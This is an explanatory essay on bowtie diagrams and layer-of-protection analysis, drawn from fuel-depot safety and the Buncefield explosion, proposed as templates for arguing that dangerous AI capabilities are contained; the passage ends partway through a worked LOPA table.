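# Bowtie analysis and layer-of-protection analysis as templates for AI risk arguments

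## Risk arguments that start from a hazard already present

Bowtie analysis and layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) are methods that chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots use to judge whether a dangerous operation is safe enough to run. A bowtie diagram shows what could make people lose control of something dangerous, what harm could follow, and which measures guard against both. LOPA estimates the yearly frequency of an accident along one route through such a diagram, and the analyst compares it with the highest frequency that the company or its regulator will accept. Both methods take the danger as given. Developers of AI models increasingly have to argue from the same starting point, because they can no longer rule out that their models have dangerous capabilities.

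### Inability and containment

One way to show that an AI model is safe is to show that it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question, just as a depot that stores only water needs no defence against a petrol fire. This is called the inability argument.

The other way is to concede that the system could cause the harm and show that the measures around it are adequate. The operator of a petrol depot can only argue this way, because people buy petrol to burn it and no test could rule out that hazard.

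An inability argument needs evidence about the model itself, because if the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it does not matter who uses it or whether the filters are working. A containment argument needs evidence about equipment, maintenance, staff and contractors, and it has to stay true every day. A missing part can invalidate it even if the petrol has not changed.

Developers support an inability argument by testing the model on a task that someone would have to master on the way to the harm, such as correcting a faulty laboratory protocol. They give the model good tools and skilled prompting, and if it still fails, they infer that it could not manage the harder task either. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model could cause the harm, since a written test leaves out the practical work that a real attack would need, but it still removes the premise of the inability argument.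 Once models score close to the maximum, the test is saturated and can no longer support a claim of inability for those models or stronger ones. A harder test may restore the argument for a while, but for weapons, nobody is allowed to run the hardest test.

In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry under the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the rating and the accompanying safeguards as a precaution.

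On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the next level up, "Critical", in cybersecurity. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model at that level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, both of which are containment measures. Anthropic has likewise made a CB-1 finding, under its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for Claude Opus 5.5, launched on 22 September 2026.

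A developer can still argue that its system is unable to cause one kind of harm while arguing that another kind is contained. Where it argues containment, it should explain each measure and how often the measures could all fail, as a depot operator should for the depot's neighbours.

### The Buncefield overflow and explosion

Early on 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, and the vapour exploded. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate such sites as the Competent Authority, investigated for more than four years and published their findings in the official account, *Buncefield*.

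Tank 912 could hold six million litres. Petrol began flowing into it by pipeline at 18:50 on the Saturday. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and supplied the readings for three alarms set at different heights. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling, and because the reading never reached the height of any alarm, none sounded. Control room staff usually relied on the alarms, so nothing prompted the supervisor to act.

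The tank had a separate switch higher up, which should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it did neither. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in place for the switch to work. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only there to stop tampering, and they left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay or fall in a position that disabled the switch.

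Petrol started to spill from vents in the tank roof at 05:37. There was no wind, and a white cloud spread to a diameter of about 360 metres, beyond the edge of the site. Tanker drivers and members of the public noticed it and warned the staff. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then.

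The explosion injured over 40 people and killed nobody, though the industrial estate next door would have been much busier on a working day. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days. Each tank stood inside a bund, a retaining wall meant to hold spilled liquid, but several bunds leaked at the joints and where pipes passed through them. Fuel and firefighting foam flowed off the site and into the chalk below, a source of drinking water. Five companies were later convicted, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their combined fines and costs at almost £10 million.

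The depot had many safeguards on paper, but the gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and the operations manager did not know how often this happened. The control room screen also showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected.

British rules also required the operator to submit a safety report, which is a written argument that the hazard is contained. A contractor prepared the report, and the operator's board never scrutinised it. It claimed that the bunds complied with industry codes when they did not, and the Competent Authority concluded that some of its contents were "aspirational". Nobody had misjudged the hazard of the petrol, but the report was wrong about the condition of the barriers meant to contain it.

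### Hazard, barrier, frequency and probability

*Visualising Risk Reduction* (Chambers, McCulloch and Li, 2024) defines a hazard as an operation, activity or material with the potential to cause harm. A hazard in this sense is present every day, even when nothing goes wrong. At Buncefield, the hazard was the petrol in the tank, and the overflow was the top event, the moment at which control of the hazard is lost. For an AI model, the hazard is the dangerous capability.

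A barrier is a complete measure that can, by itself, stop a threat from causing the top event or reduce its consequences. An alarm is only part of a barrier, because someone must hear it, understand it and be able to close a valve in time. The barrier includes the alarm, the person's response and the valve. The automatic switch on Tank 912 should have been a barrier before the overflow, and the bund should have been one after it.

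Frequency and probability are easy to confuse. A frequency is how often something happens in a given period, such as 50 tank fills a year, and it can be greater than 1. A probability is the chance that something happens on a given occasion, so it lies between 0 and 1 and has no unit of time.

Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, shows how the two combine, using an invented depot that resembles Buncefield. Suppose that staff connect a delivery to the wrong tank on one occasion in 200, a probability of 0.005, and that the depot fills tanks 50 times a year:

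0.005 per fill × 50 fills per year = 0.25 per year

That is one such mistake every four years, and each could overfill a tank if nothing else prevented it. If the depot doubled its deliveries and its staff stayed just as careful, the mistake would occur every two years, even though its probability per delivery would be the same. Buncefield itself handled four times as much fuel in 2005 as in the late 1960s, and the Competent Authority found that the growth had also put its staff under more pressure.

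For equipment, the analyst usually starts with a frequency. Chambers assumes that a level gauge fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. The failure can cause an overflow only while a tank is filling. Fifty 24-hour fills take up 1,200 of the 8,760 hours in a year, a fraction of 0.137. The relevant frequency is therefore 0.1 × 0.137, or about 0.014 a year.

This reduction holds only if the gauge is working when each fill begins. If it broke last week and nobody noticed, the idle hours offer no protection. The same applies to any device that can fail unnoticed, as the switch on Tank 912 did.

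The starting figure needs as much care. The gauge at Buncefield failed fourteen times in the 102 days before the explosion, a rate of roughly 50 a year, compared with 0.1 a year in the example. The comparison is rough, because staff caught most of the failures before they could do harm, and Chambers warns that neither he nor HSE endorses his figures for use elsewhere. Even so, an analyst would have learned very little about that gauge from a typical value for gauges in general.

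### How the two methods fit together

A bowtie for a petrol tank has the overfill at its centre. Lines run in from the left, one for each cause, and out to the right, one for each outcome. Chambers and colleagues work through a tank with four causes:

- a delivery too large for the tank;
- a delivery to the wrong tank;
- a failed valve;
- a failure to stop the supply.

The five outcomes range from a spill that never ignites to a vapour cloud explosion. Any of the four causes can lead to any outcome, so the diagram contains 20 paths.

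A LOPA scenario assigns numbers to one of these paths. For a delivery to the wrong tank that ends in an explosion, the analyst estimates how often the mistake occurs and multiplies that frequency by each barrier's probability of failure. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes the result as an order-of-magnitude approximation for a single pair of cause and consequence. A reassuring result for one path therefore does not show that the tank is safe. The total frequency of the explosion is the sum of the frequencies of all the paths that lead to it, and it can be calculated only after someone has drawn those paths.

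The standard guide to the diagram is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, and the Energy Institute (EI) in Britain. It treats the bowtie as a qualitative tool, meant to be clear to managers, operators and the public. The diagram leaves out circumstances such as the wind, but LOPA can include them as probabilities. In Chambers's example, the air at the depot is calm enough 3% of the time for a large cloud to form.

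Bowtie analysis and LOPA both rely on other methods to identify hazards. CCPS and EI refer readers elsewhere for that step, and LOPA works on scenarios that an earlier study has identified. A cause that nobody thought of will be missing from both the bowtie diagram and the LOPA calculation. AI developers face a further difficulty because an attacker, unlike petrol, may search for the path that the analyst missed.

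### Where the methods came from

CCPS and EI say the exact origin of the bowtie is unclear, but they repeat the usual account, in which it was first mentioned in course notes from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) for a lecture at the University of Queensland in Australia. Pilkington, in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, dates the notes to 1979, credits the method to David Gill of ICI, and reports a belief that people first called the drawings "butterfly diagrams".

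*ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a 2017 history written for the Institution of Chemical Engineers by Mark Latham, who had worked for ICI in Australia, gives a different account. A former colleague told Latham that Gill was already presenting the technique on an internal ICI course in 1975. Gill's paper was part of the 1979 course notes, but by this account the notes only reached staff at Queensland in 2007. If so, the lecture in Australia may never have taken place, and later writers may have combined the date of the notes with the place where they turned up.

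A point in favour of Latham's version is that it explains where the Queensland story could have come from, but it relies on what retired engineers remembered some 40 years later. Shell was the first major company to adopt the bowtie throughout its business. Latham's account of how Shell came across the method also relies on memory, as one of the teachers recalls showing it to Shell staff in the Netherlands in 1991. Chambers and colleagues trace the underlying idea further back, to a model of hazards, barriers and targets that Haddon published in 1973.

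LOPA's history is clearer. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *LOPA method*, the American chemical manufacturers' association recommended at the end of the 1980s that companies take protective layers into account. Several companies then developed the numerical method internally during the 1990s. *LOPA* (2019), a conference abstract, names Art Dowell at Rohm & Haas and William Bridges at ARCO Chemical and the consultancy JBF Associates as developers. Both men co-wrote the 2026 paper by Bridges and colleagues, so its account of who invented LOPA describes their own work. The publication history is easier to check. Several companies presented papers in 1997, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety published the first textbook in 2001.

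LOPA was motivated partly by a dispute about money and equipment. Early standards would have required automatic shutdown systems of a fixed quality wherever the possible consequence was severe enough, with little regard for existing protection. Bridges and colleagues recall that some of LOPA's originators needed a way to show that a plant's other layers were sufficient. LOPA has also been used to show that more protection is needed. After Buncefield, a British task force told fuel sites to assess systematically how reliable their overfill protection had to be, and LOPA became the recommended method. Chambers, who helped to write the guidance, later reviewed the studies that companies submitted.

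## How a bowtie diagram is built

A bowtie is best built by a team of operators, maintenance staff and engineers, who can start with sticky notes on a large sheet of paper and move them around as they argue. In *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017) recommend a fixed order of work. The team agrees on the hazard and the top event first, then adds the consequences, the threats and the barriers, and finally the conditions that could weaken each barrier. Manton and colleagues, who sat on the committee behind the CCPS and EI book, use a petrol tank like the one at Buncefield as their worked example.

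### Hazard, top event, consequences and threats

The hazard description should include scale and setting. Manton and colleagues reject "LPG" (liquefied petroleum gas) as too vague and prefer "storing 50 tons of LPG in a bullet" (a type of pressure vessel). For the tank, a suitable hazard would be storing six million litres of petrol in a tank that staff fill by pipeline.

The top event is the overflow. At that moment petrol is running down the side of the tank, but nobody is hurt yet, and someone could still stop the flow or keep sparks away. CCPS traces the name "top event" to fault trees, diagrams that put the unwanted event at the top, though a bowtie puts it in the middle.

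The team identifies the consequences before the threats, because knowing how bad the event could be helps it define the threats. It describes the worst credible outcomes, assuming that no mitigation barrier works. For the tank, the two main outcomes are an explosion that could kill people nearby if the vapour ignites, and a petrol spill that could pollute the groundwater even without ignition.

A threat must be specific and sufficient to cause the top event by itself if there are no barriers. In an example from Manton and colleagues, the threat is driving a car at speed, and the brakes are part of a barrier. Brake failure is not a threat, because a car without brakes can stand harmlessly in a garage. Similarly, the threat that can overfill a tank is a delivery larger than the space left in it. A stuck gauge is not a threat, because it cannot overfill a tank that nobody is filling.

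LOPA does not always draw this line in the same place. In Chambers's example, a gauge failure during a fill starts an accident scenario. An analyst moving from the diagram to the calculation therefore cannot simply copy the threats as initiating events.

CCPS and EI also say that "human error" should not be listed as a threat, and they advise asking which barrier the error would defeat. When a supervisor overlooks an alarm, the petrol is already flowing, and the error defeats the alarm. But sending a delivery to the wrong tank could itself cause an overflow, so the diagram should show the misdirected delivery as the threat.

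### What counts as a barrier

Prevention barriers go between a threat and the top event, and mitigation barriers go between the top event and a consequence. The team draws them in the order they should operate. Under the CCPS and EI rules, every barrier must be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective prevention barrier can stop the threat completely on its own. It has to be big, strong and fast enough to do so. A valve that takes ten minutes to close is no use if the tank will overflow in five.

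The standard is lower for mitigation barriers, which need only reduce the harm significantly. Manton and colleagues describe a water curtain that works in half of all wind directions and, when it works, cuts the effects of an ammonia leak by 70%. If every wind direction were equally likely, the average reduction would be 35%.

Barriers must be independent of the threat and of each other, meaning that nothing is likely to disable two of them at once. At Buncefield, the level display and three alarms shared a gauge, so they could count as at most one barrier. For a vessel at risk of excess pressure, CCPS and EI count four barriers, but allow a fifth if the alarm's instruments are separate from those of the normal control system.

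A barrier is auditable if it has a stated performance standard and someone can check that it works. The emergency stop button at Buncefield would fail that check because it was not connected.

Active barriers, which respond to a problem, must also be able to detect it, decide what to do and act. A shut-off valve alone does not count, because it can block the pipe but cannot detect that the tank is nearly full. It becomes part of a barrier when a sensor measures the level and a controller closes the valve once the reading reaches a limit. If the sensor sticks, the valve will stay open even if the valve itself is in perfect condition.

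Counting the parts of a barrier separately makes a site look better protected than it is. *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, by Krishna, McGrath and colleagues, gives the example of a gas detector, an operator who assesses the reading and an emergency shutdown system. Together these form one barrier, but a carelessly drawn diagram would show them as three.

Manton and colleagues distinguish five types of barrier:

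| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive hardware | It works by being there | A bund or blast wall |
| Continuous hardware | It runs all the time | A ventilation system |
| Active hardware | Equipment detects, decides and acts | A level sensor, controller and shut-off valve |
| Active hardware and human | People and equipment share the three steps | An alarm, and an operator who closes a valve |
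| Active human | People carry out all three steps, using equipment where necessary | An operator who finds a leak on a round and isolates it |

Passive hardware is usually the strongest type of barrier, and active human barriers are usually the weakest. Passive barriers can still fail, as the bunds at Buncefield did when burning petrol melted their sealant.

### What keeps a barrier working

Once the barriers are in place, the team asks how each could fail. The possible causes of failure are called degradation factors and are drawn on side branches from the barrier. A degradation factor cannot cause the top event, because it only weakens a barrier that may not be needed at the time. The measures that guard against degradation factors are called degradation controls. Manton and colleagues called them "safeguards" in 2017, but the committee changed the name before the book came out.

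One barrier on the tank is an alarm that an operator responds to. The alarm could break, and the controls against that are preventive maintenance and prompt repair. The operator could also fail to respond. Manton and colleagues give four reasons: the operator does not see the alarm, does not know what to do, is physically unfit to do it, or is mentally unfit to do it. Each reason needs its own control, since training, for example, helps an operator who does not know what to do but not one who cannot see the alarm.

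Another barrier is the automatic system that stops the flow when the level gets too high. CCPS and EI point out that it could fail because nobody inspects it, or because a technician puts it back into service incorrectly after maintenance. The missing padlock on Tank 912 was an example of incorrect return to service. The controls against these failures are an inspection plan, competent technicians and a written procedure for checking the system.

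Training, audits and procedures matter, but they don't qualify as barriers, although companies often want to show them that way. None of them can stop petrol flowing into a tank. A trained operator can, but only with a way to detect the level and a valve to close. Audits act even less directly, since an audit may find that inspections are overdue, but someone then has to carry them out.

These measures also support many barriers at once. Showing training next to every barrier would make the diagram too cluttered to read, so CCPS and EI leave most such measures to the site's safety management system. They make exceptions where one measure is critical to a particular barrier, such as the competence of an operator who controls a reaction that generates its own heat. A team that wants more detail can draw a second bowtie showing what could undermine the degradation controls.

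### Too many barriers

CCPS and EI give an example of a bowtie that doesn't follow these rules. A drilling contractor drew it for the control of an oil or gas well, with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. CCPS and EI accept that most of these items were probably important, but say that most were degradation controls supporting a small number of real barriers.

Applying the rules usually leaves one to five barriers on each threat path. This range is not directly comparable with the contractor's totals, which cover the whole diagram. Twenty prevention barriers across five threats would average only four per path. The stronger objection to the contractor's diagram is that most of the items could not have stopped anything by themselves.

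CCPS and EI worry most that managers and operators may see 52 boxes on a diagram and conclude that an accident is impossible. Adding a barrier can also be the wrong response to weak ones. If the existing barriers have decayed through poor maintenance, Manton and colleagues expect a new one to decay as well.

### Why the authors advise against scores

CCPS and EI advise against giving each barrier a score and passing or failing the site on the total. They report that some companies tried numerical scoring and then gave it up.

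Part of the difficulty is that a score can mix a barrier's strength as designed with its current condition. A shutdown system can be well designed, for example, but useless today because its sensor is broken.

The company also has to decide how much weight to give the sensor, the controller and the valve, and how far to lower the score when one of them is degraded. Neither decision has an obvious answer, and staff may learn to game whichever rule the company adopts. Scoring also takes time that the team could spend on repairs.

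CCPS and EI prefer a simple colour code for a barrier's condition. Green means the barrier is in place and effective, yellow means it is working below its intended standard, and red means it is missing or unavailable. White means there is no current information, and some companies use black for a barrier that someone has switched off. The colours are meant to start a discussion about whether the threats have changed, whether it is safe to carry on, and what to repair first.

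Colours can mislead too. Some companies display them on a dashboard, which may show a barrier as green only because it was working when someone last entered data, perhaps months or years ago.

A team can still use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Manton and colleagues accept that a team may record a barrier's reliability as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the barrier fails when needed. Unlike a barrier score of 7 out of 10, a PFD has a definite meaning.

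### Fault trees and event trees

The left side of a bowtie resembles a fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes. Each junction in the tree is a logic gate. An "or" gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, while an "and" gate means all of them must occur. The right side resembles an event tree, which works forwards from an event and splits at each uncertain step, such as whether the vapour ignites.

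A bowtie uses a simple version of this logic. A threat leads to an overflow if the threat occurs *and* every barrier on its path fails. The overflow occurs if this happens on the first path *or* any other.

The simplification makes the diagram easier to read but removes some information. In a fault tree, the analyst can put the same faulty gauge beneath two safety systems to show that one fault disables both. In a bowtie, the two systems appear as separate boxes whether or not they share the gauge. The independence rule is supposed to prevent the team from treating such systems as independent, but the team has to apply it without help from the diagram.

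### ReSonAte: a bowtie with changing probabilities

A standard bowtie contains no numbers, but researchers have tried several ways of adding them. In *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) developed a version for autonomous vehicles in which the probability that a barrier works depends on the current state of the system, including any faults, the weather and the readings from monitoring software.

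Their main example is a car in a driving simulator. One threat is a slow or stopped vehicle ahead. The top event is approaching it too fast, and the consequence is a collision. The prevention barrier is a neural network that steers and slows the car using its cameras. If the network fails, an automatic braking system that relies on radar is the mitigation barrier. For a given state *s*, the calculation is:

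collision rate in *s* = threat rate in *s* × P(network fails in *s*) × P(braking fails in *s*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car meets one stopped vehicle a minute. With clear cameras, the network fails to slow the car in 10% of cases, and the braking system fails in 20% of the cases that remain:

1 per minute × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 collisions per minute

That is one collision every 50 minutes. If dirt blocks a camera and the network's failure probability rises to 0.4, the diagram stays the same, but the rate becomes 0.08 a minute, or one collision every 12.5 minutes.

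Hartsell and colleagues estimated the probabilities from simulations in which only one threat could occur. For conditions that were either present or absent, such as a blocked camera, they used Laplace's rule of succession. If a barrier fails *k* times in *n* trials, the estimated failure probability is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This keeps the estimate above zero even when a barrier never fails in a short run of trials. For example, a barrier with no failures in 20 trials gets 1/22, or about 0.05.

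They then compared the predictions with the outcomes of 608 simulated scenes. The changing estimates fitted the collisions better than a single average rate of 0.829 a minute, even though that average was calculated from the same collisions. At rates above about one collision a minute, the method tended to predict too many.

The test was easy in an important respect because collisions were so common. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random simulations of a mature system would seldom produce the rare combinations of conditions that cause accidents.

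The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently once the state is known, which is less restrictive than assuming they are always independent. For example, heavy rain makes the radar noisier and may also spoil the camera images, and the calculation can raise both failure probabilities when it rains. But it cannot account for a shared weakness missing from the description of the state. Hartsell and colleagues also say that their bowties describe linear sequences of events and cannot represent more complex interactions.

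### The systems-safety objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, considers that last limitation serious. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that bowties and other traditional methods treat accidents as chains of failures to be interrupted with barriers. Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact in a harmful way. Software makes such accidents more common because it carries out its instructions even when they are wrong for the situation, rather than wearing out or breaking like a valve.

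Her main example is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and the procedure was to warm it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed the catalyst and the ethylbenzene would not react. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests.

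The ethylbenzene and the catalyst did react and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose above its limit. An automatic system shut the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the stack where the plant burned waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The operators thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal during a restart, and they added more heat. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded.

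Leveson stresses that the automatic system and the relief devices all worked as designed. A bowtie for liquid entering the flare could have shown the automatic closure as an effective barrier without indicating that it would stop gas from escaping the reactor.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It also criticises risk estimates that multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, especially when the manufacturer has merely asserted that those probabilities are low. This criticism is a greater problem for LOPA than for a bowtie without numbers.

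### System-theoretic process analysis

Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a computer or a person such as a manager, acts on a picture of what is happening, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. If the picture is wrong, an accident can happen even if nothing has broken. Leveson presented an accident model based on systems theory in an earlier paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*.

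STPA has four steps, which can be illustrated with the petrol tank:

1. The team identifies the losses it wants to prevent, such as deaths and pollution, and the dangerous states that could lead to them. An overfull tank is one such state. STPA calls these states "hazards", whereas in a bowtie the hazard is the petrol.
2. It draws the control structure, which includes the supervisor, the control system, the valves and the gauge. It can also include managers and regulators.
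3. It looks for control actions that would be unsafe. One is leaving the inlet valve open when the tank is full.
4. It works out why someone might do that. The gauge may have stuck, so that the supervisor believes the level is steady. The supervisor may also be too busy with other deliveries to check.

The third step could have exposed the danger at Moerdijk, because it includes asking when a normally safe action becomes unsafe. Shutting the outlet to the flare keeps liquid out of the flare, but it is dangerous while the reactor is producing gas. But the team would still have had to question the belief that no gas would form.

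Leveson cites a comparison at a fertiliser plant as the best evidence for STPA. Before the plant opened, an expert team examined part of it using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured search for ways a process could depart from intended conditions. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement to close a gas valve during a particular shutdown, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire. Both methods found useful problems, and Leveson reports that they differed mainly in what the HAZOP had not considered adequately.

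This is a single case, reported by the person who developed the theory behind STPA, and she says that most published comparisons are weak. It compares STPA with HAZOP rather than with a bowtie, but it is still relevant because bowtie teams often take their threats from a HAZOP.

### What the defenders reply

Krishna and colleagues answer that a bowtie summarises the controls an organisation relies on, "whatever the causal mechanisms involved", so it does not have to assume that accidents happen in a straight line. On this view, STPA is used to work out how a system could cause harm, while a bowtie shows what is in place to prevent that harm and whether it works. A site needs both, and a supervisor can read the bowtie on a single page.

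Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends the related "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. Leveson had compared this model to a row of dominoes. Hopkins replies that a falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas the failure of one barrier does not normally cause the next to fail. Each failure is necessary for the accident but not enough to cause it alone. The same is true of the barriers in a bowtie that follows the independence rule.

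Hopkins's reply addresses the point about dominoes but does not fully address Moerdijk, where one protective system disabled another. Part of the disagreement is about words. Leveson says that the relief devices worked as designed, but under the CCPS and EI rules, a device that cannot release the gas fast enough is not effective against that threat, so it does not count as a barrier. However, the team could have reached that conclusion before the explosion only if it had known that the reaction was possible.

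A bowtie can record such an interaction once someone has found it. The closure of the flare outlet would appear as a degradation factor on the barrier that releases pressure. But the drawing rules don't include a method for finding the interaction, and there is a stronger case for using STPA to do that. Leveson says that her approach extends the older assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them, so a team can use STPA to search for dangerous interactions and then add them to the bowtie.

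## How layer-of-protection analysis gives each layer a number

An analyst using LOPA estimates the frequency of one harm in a bowtie by working out the frequency of each path that ends in it and adding them up. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), written by representatives of industry, trade unions and regulators after the Buncefield explosion, contains detailed instructions for doing this for fuel tanks.

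### The formula

For each initiating event, the calculation is:

frequency of harm = initiating frequency × enabling condition × conditional modifiers × PFD of each layer

The initiating frequency is how many times a year the trouble starts, such as when a gauge sticks. The enabling condition is the probability that the plant is in a state where the trouble matters; a stuck gauge matters only while a tank is filling. Conditional modifiers are the probabilities of other circumstances the harm requires, such as calm weather or a spark. The PFD, or probability of failure on demand, is the probability that the layer fails when it is needed.

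The analyst does this for every initiating event and adds the answers. In symbols:

f = Σᵢ (fᵢ × Eᵢ × Mᵢ × PFDᵢ₁ × PFDᵢ₂ × …)

The index *i* numbers the initiating events, *E* stands for the enabling conditions, and *M* is the product of the conditional modifiers. Each PFD is indexed by *i* because a layer that works against one initiating event may be useless against another.

Suppose a problem starts once every ten years and always causes harm unless one of two layers stops it. If each layer has a PFD of 0.1, the harm occurs 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once every thousand years. Each layer makes the harm ten times rarer, which is a tenfold credit.

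If the total is above the target frequency, the analyst divides the target by the total to find the PFD a further layer would need. With a target of once in 10,000 years, the invented plant needs one more layer with a PFD of 0.1. British law requires operators to reduce the risk of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable, so meeting the target isn't always enough there.

In its simplest form, LOPA uses pessimistic figures rounded to the nearest power of ten. Some companies instead use results from fault trees and studies of human error. The HSE guidance accepts both approaches but calls for more evidence as the analysis becomes more detailed. It also warns that detailed assumptions are harder to keep true. For instance, a depot may take more deliveries when business improves, without anyone realising that the LOPA is now out of date.

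### What a layer must show to earn credit

A protection layer has to pass the same tests as a barrier on a bowtie: it must be effective, independent and auditable.

Whether a layer is effective depends on the harm being analysed. A bund can keep spilled petrol out of the groundwater, so it may get credit in a LOPA for pollution, but it gets none in a LOPA for an explosion because it can't stop a vapour cloud from forming. Even a gas detector linked to a shut-off valve may act too late to prevent an explosion, because in still air the cloud can remain explosive for some time after the flow has stopped.

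The layer must also be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, notes that the analyst can multiply the PFDs only if this condition holds, and recommends a method such as a fault tree when the layers depend on each other. Under the strictest version of the rule in the HSE guidance, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or a person count as one.

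In a more detailed LOPA, the analyst may accept "sufficient" independence after examining how each part could fail. If a gauge fails, the operator who was watching it might still respond to a separate alarm. But if the operator forgot to stop the delivery, it is harder to justify crediting the same person's response to an alarm.

For a layer to be auditable, someone must be able to check that it still works, and the time between checks affects the PFD. If a device fails unnoticed λ times a year and staff test it every *T* years, a common approximation is:

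PFD = ½ × λ × T

The formula includes the half because a failure happens, on average, midway between two tests. A switch that fails 0.2 times a year has a PFD of 0.1 with yearly tests and about 0.008 with monthly tests. If the staff stop testing it, the PFD rises even though the switch hasn't changed. The guidance calls for similar tests of people, such as emergency exercises that show whether operators respond correctly and in time.

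### The limit of 0.1

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. It sets requirements for how companies specify, design, test and maintain these systems, and for how they control changes. It grades the systems by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level corresponds to a range of PFDs:

| Level | PFD |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
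| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |

An analyst can't assign a PFD below 0.1 to an alarm or automatic trip that does not meet the standard. Similarly, when the initiating event is the failure of an ordinary control system, the analyst can't assume fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or roughly 0.1 a year.

These limits apply even if the system's record looks better. According to the guidance, staff may modify an ordinary control system without the checks that IEC 61511 requires, and the old record may then no longer apply to the running system.

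The best value a site can claim for such a system is 0.1, and the site still has to show that the system achieves it. The limit doesn't apply to other types of protection, such as pressure relief valves, but they still have to pass the three tests.

### Conditional modifiers

A conditional modifier of 0.1 lowers the calculated frequency as much as a layer with a PFD of 0.1, even though it doesn't require anyone to install or maintain anything. The HSE guidance therefore applies the same three tests to modifiers.

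Independence can be hard to establish here too. A depot may be nearly empty at night, so people are unlikely to be near the tank. But if the procedure for a suspected leak sends operators out to investigate, the overflow brings people into the danger area. Emergency equipment can also provide the spark, as the firewater pump probably did at Buncefield.

The weather and the number of people on site are also linked. The calm, stable conditions that allow a large cloud to form occur mainly between 4 p.m. and 8 a.m. The guidance tells analysts to start with the number of people present at night, then check the less likely case of calm weather during the day, when more people would be at risk.

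It mostly describes what to consider for each modifier instead of recommending a value, because analysts had often copied figures from the literature and ignored the caveats that came with them.

### Choosing the target

The target depends on how many people could die. In the guidance, one accident scenario at one tank is "broadly acceptable" below these frequencies:

| Possible deaths | Yearly frequency | Equivalent to once in |
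|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| 2 to 10 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years |
| 11 to 50 | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years |

Between these lines and the highest frequency in the guidance's table, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

A separate limit applies to one person's total risk from everything on the site. If a worker's chance of being killed exceeds one in a million a year, the operator should consider further measures. If an analyst lets a single tank account for that whole limit, any other danger to the same worker pushes the total over it, and ten such tanks would expose the worker to ten times the limit.

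### A petrol tank with five initiating events

Chambers carries out a full LOPA for his invented depot, which receives petrol by ship and fills tanks 50 times a year. The harm is an explosion like the one at Buncefield.

The tank has three protection layers:

- The level gauge sets off a high-level alarm, and the control room operator responds.
- A second operator checks the level using separate equipment.
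- A separate automatic trip stops the flow if the level gets too high.

Chambers gives each layer a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 where it works at all. The alarm and the trip don't qualify for a lower PFD because neither meets IEC 61511.

There are also three conditional modifiers. The probability that the cloud doesn't ignite until it is large is 0.8, the probability that someone is in the danger area is 1, and the probability of calm weather is 0.03. Their product is 0.024.

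| Initiating event | Times a year | Enabling condition | Modifiers | Alarm | Operator check | Trip | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 0.1 | 0.137 | 0.024 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.29 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Delivery to the wrong tank | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Free space miscalculated | 0.25 | 1 | 0.024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
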